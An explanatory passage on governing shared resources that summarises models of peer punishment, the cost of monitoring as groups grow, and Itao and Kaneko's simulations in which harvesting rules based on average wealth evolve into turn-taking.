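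In the model, punishing users who punished or rewarded their peers removed the incentives users gave each other and lowered both cooperation and welfare. An institution might still want to suppress peer enforcement, since punishers can look like vigilantes and rewarders like people paying bribes. Among the punishment policies, only penalising defectors directly was consistently effective. Törbel's practice of letting the official keep half of each fine fits these results, because it paid the person who enforced the rule. However, the model assumes that the institution can identify each type perfectly and that punishers never target cooperators, as people sometimes do out of spite or revenge.

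### When users can't monitor one another

The successful communities Ostrom studied mostly consisted of people who knew one another and expected to stay. The case for an outside authority is stronger when there are many users, when they can't easily watch one another, or when they have no way to talk. With the shared computing budget in the previous section, for example, a single coordinator had its biggest advantage over agents that couldn't communicate.

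*Anonymous monitoring enables turn-taking and sustainablity in collective resource governance* (Itao and Kaneko, 2025) explains how monitoring costs depend on group size. If every user watches every other, 10 users need 90 checks and 1,000 users need 999,000. A central authority that keeps a record for each user needs only 1,000 checks for the larger group, plus whatever it takes to prevent corruption. Measuring one total or average, such as the groundwater level or the number of trees cut, costs about the same for a group of any size.

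They then test whether users can govern themselves with only an average. In their simulations, each player decides at every step whether to harvest, based on the state of the resource (x), the player's own wealth (y) and the group's average wealth (Y). A player harvests when

x + Sy + AY > 0,

where S and A are numbers that offspring inherit with small random changes. Players with more wealth have more offspring. Over 3,000 generations, S became negative and A positive, which means that players wait when they are rich and harvest when they fall behind. With S = −20 and A = 17, for instance, a player on a nearly empty resource harvests only if its wealth is below about 85% of the average.

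This rule leads players to take turns, since those who have just harvested are richer and wait while others catch up. Players also punish cheaters without having to identify them. A player who harvests too often raises the average, so the others fall below it and harvest more, which depletes the resource and lowers the cheater's earnings. After one accidental harvest in a group of five, the original pattern returned within 15 steps. When one player kept cheating, the others kept harvesting more, which left everyone with a poorer resource.

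The rule prevents collapse but leaves groups far from the social optimum. In Itao and Kaneko's five-player examples, groups reached 54% to 68% of the best possible total. Moderate differences between the players' rules helped, because players then moved between larger and smaller clusters instead of leaving the same minority at a disadvantage. A designer who could measure the total and apply an accurate tax or Park and van der Schaar's affine rule could in principle do better, and would not have to wait thousands of generations for the rule to evolve.

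Large groups also remain difficult to govern even when monitoring takes little effort. The simulated rules evolve because groups that manage their resource well produce more offspring, so cooperation is more likely when more groups compete. The number of groups needed for sustainable use grew exponentially with group size when that size was fixed from the start. It grew much more slowly, as a power of group size, when groups started small and expanded gradually. A designer who wants a large population to govern itself should therefore probably begin with small groups that can work out their own rules, and enlarge them only once those rules hold.
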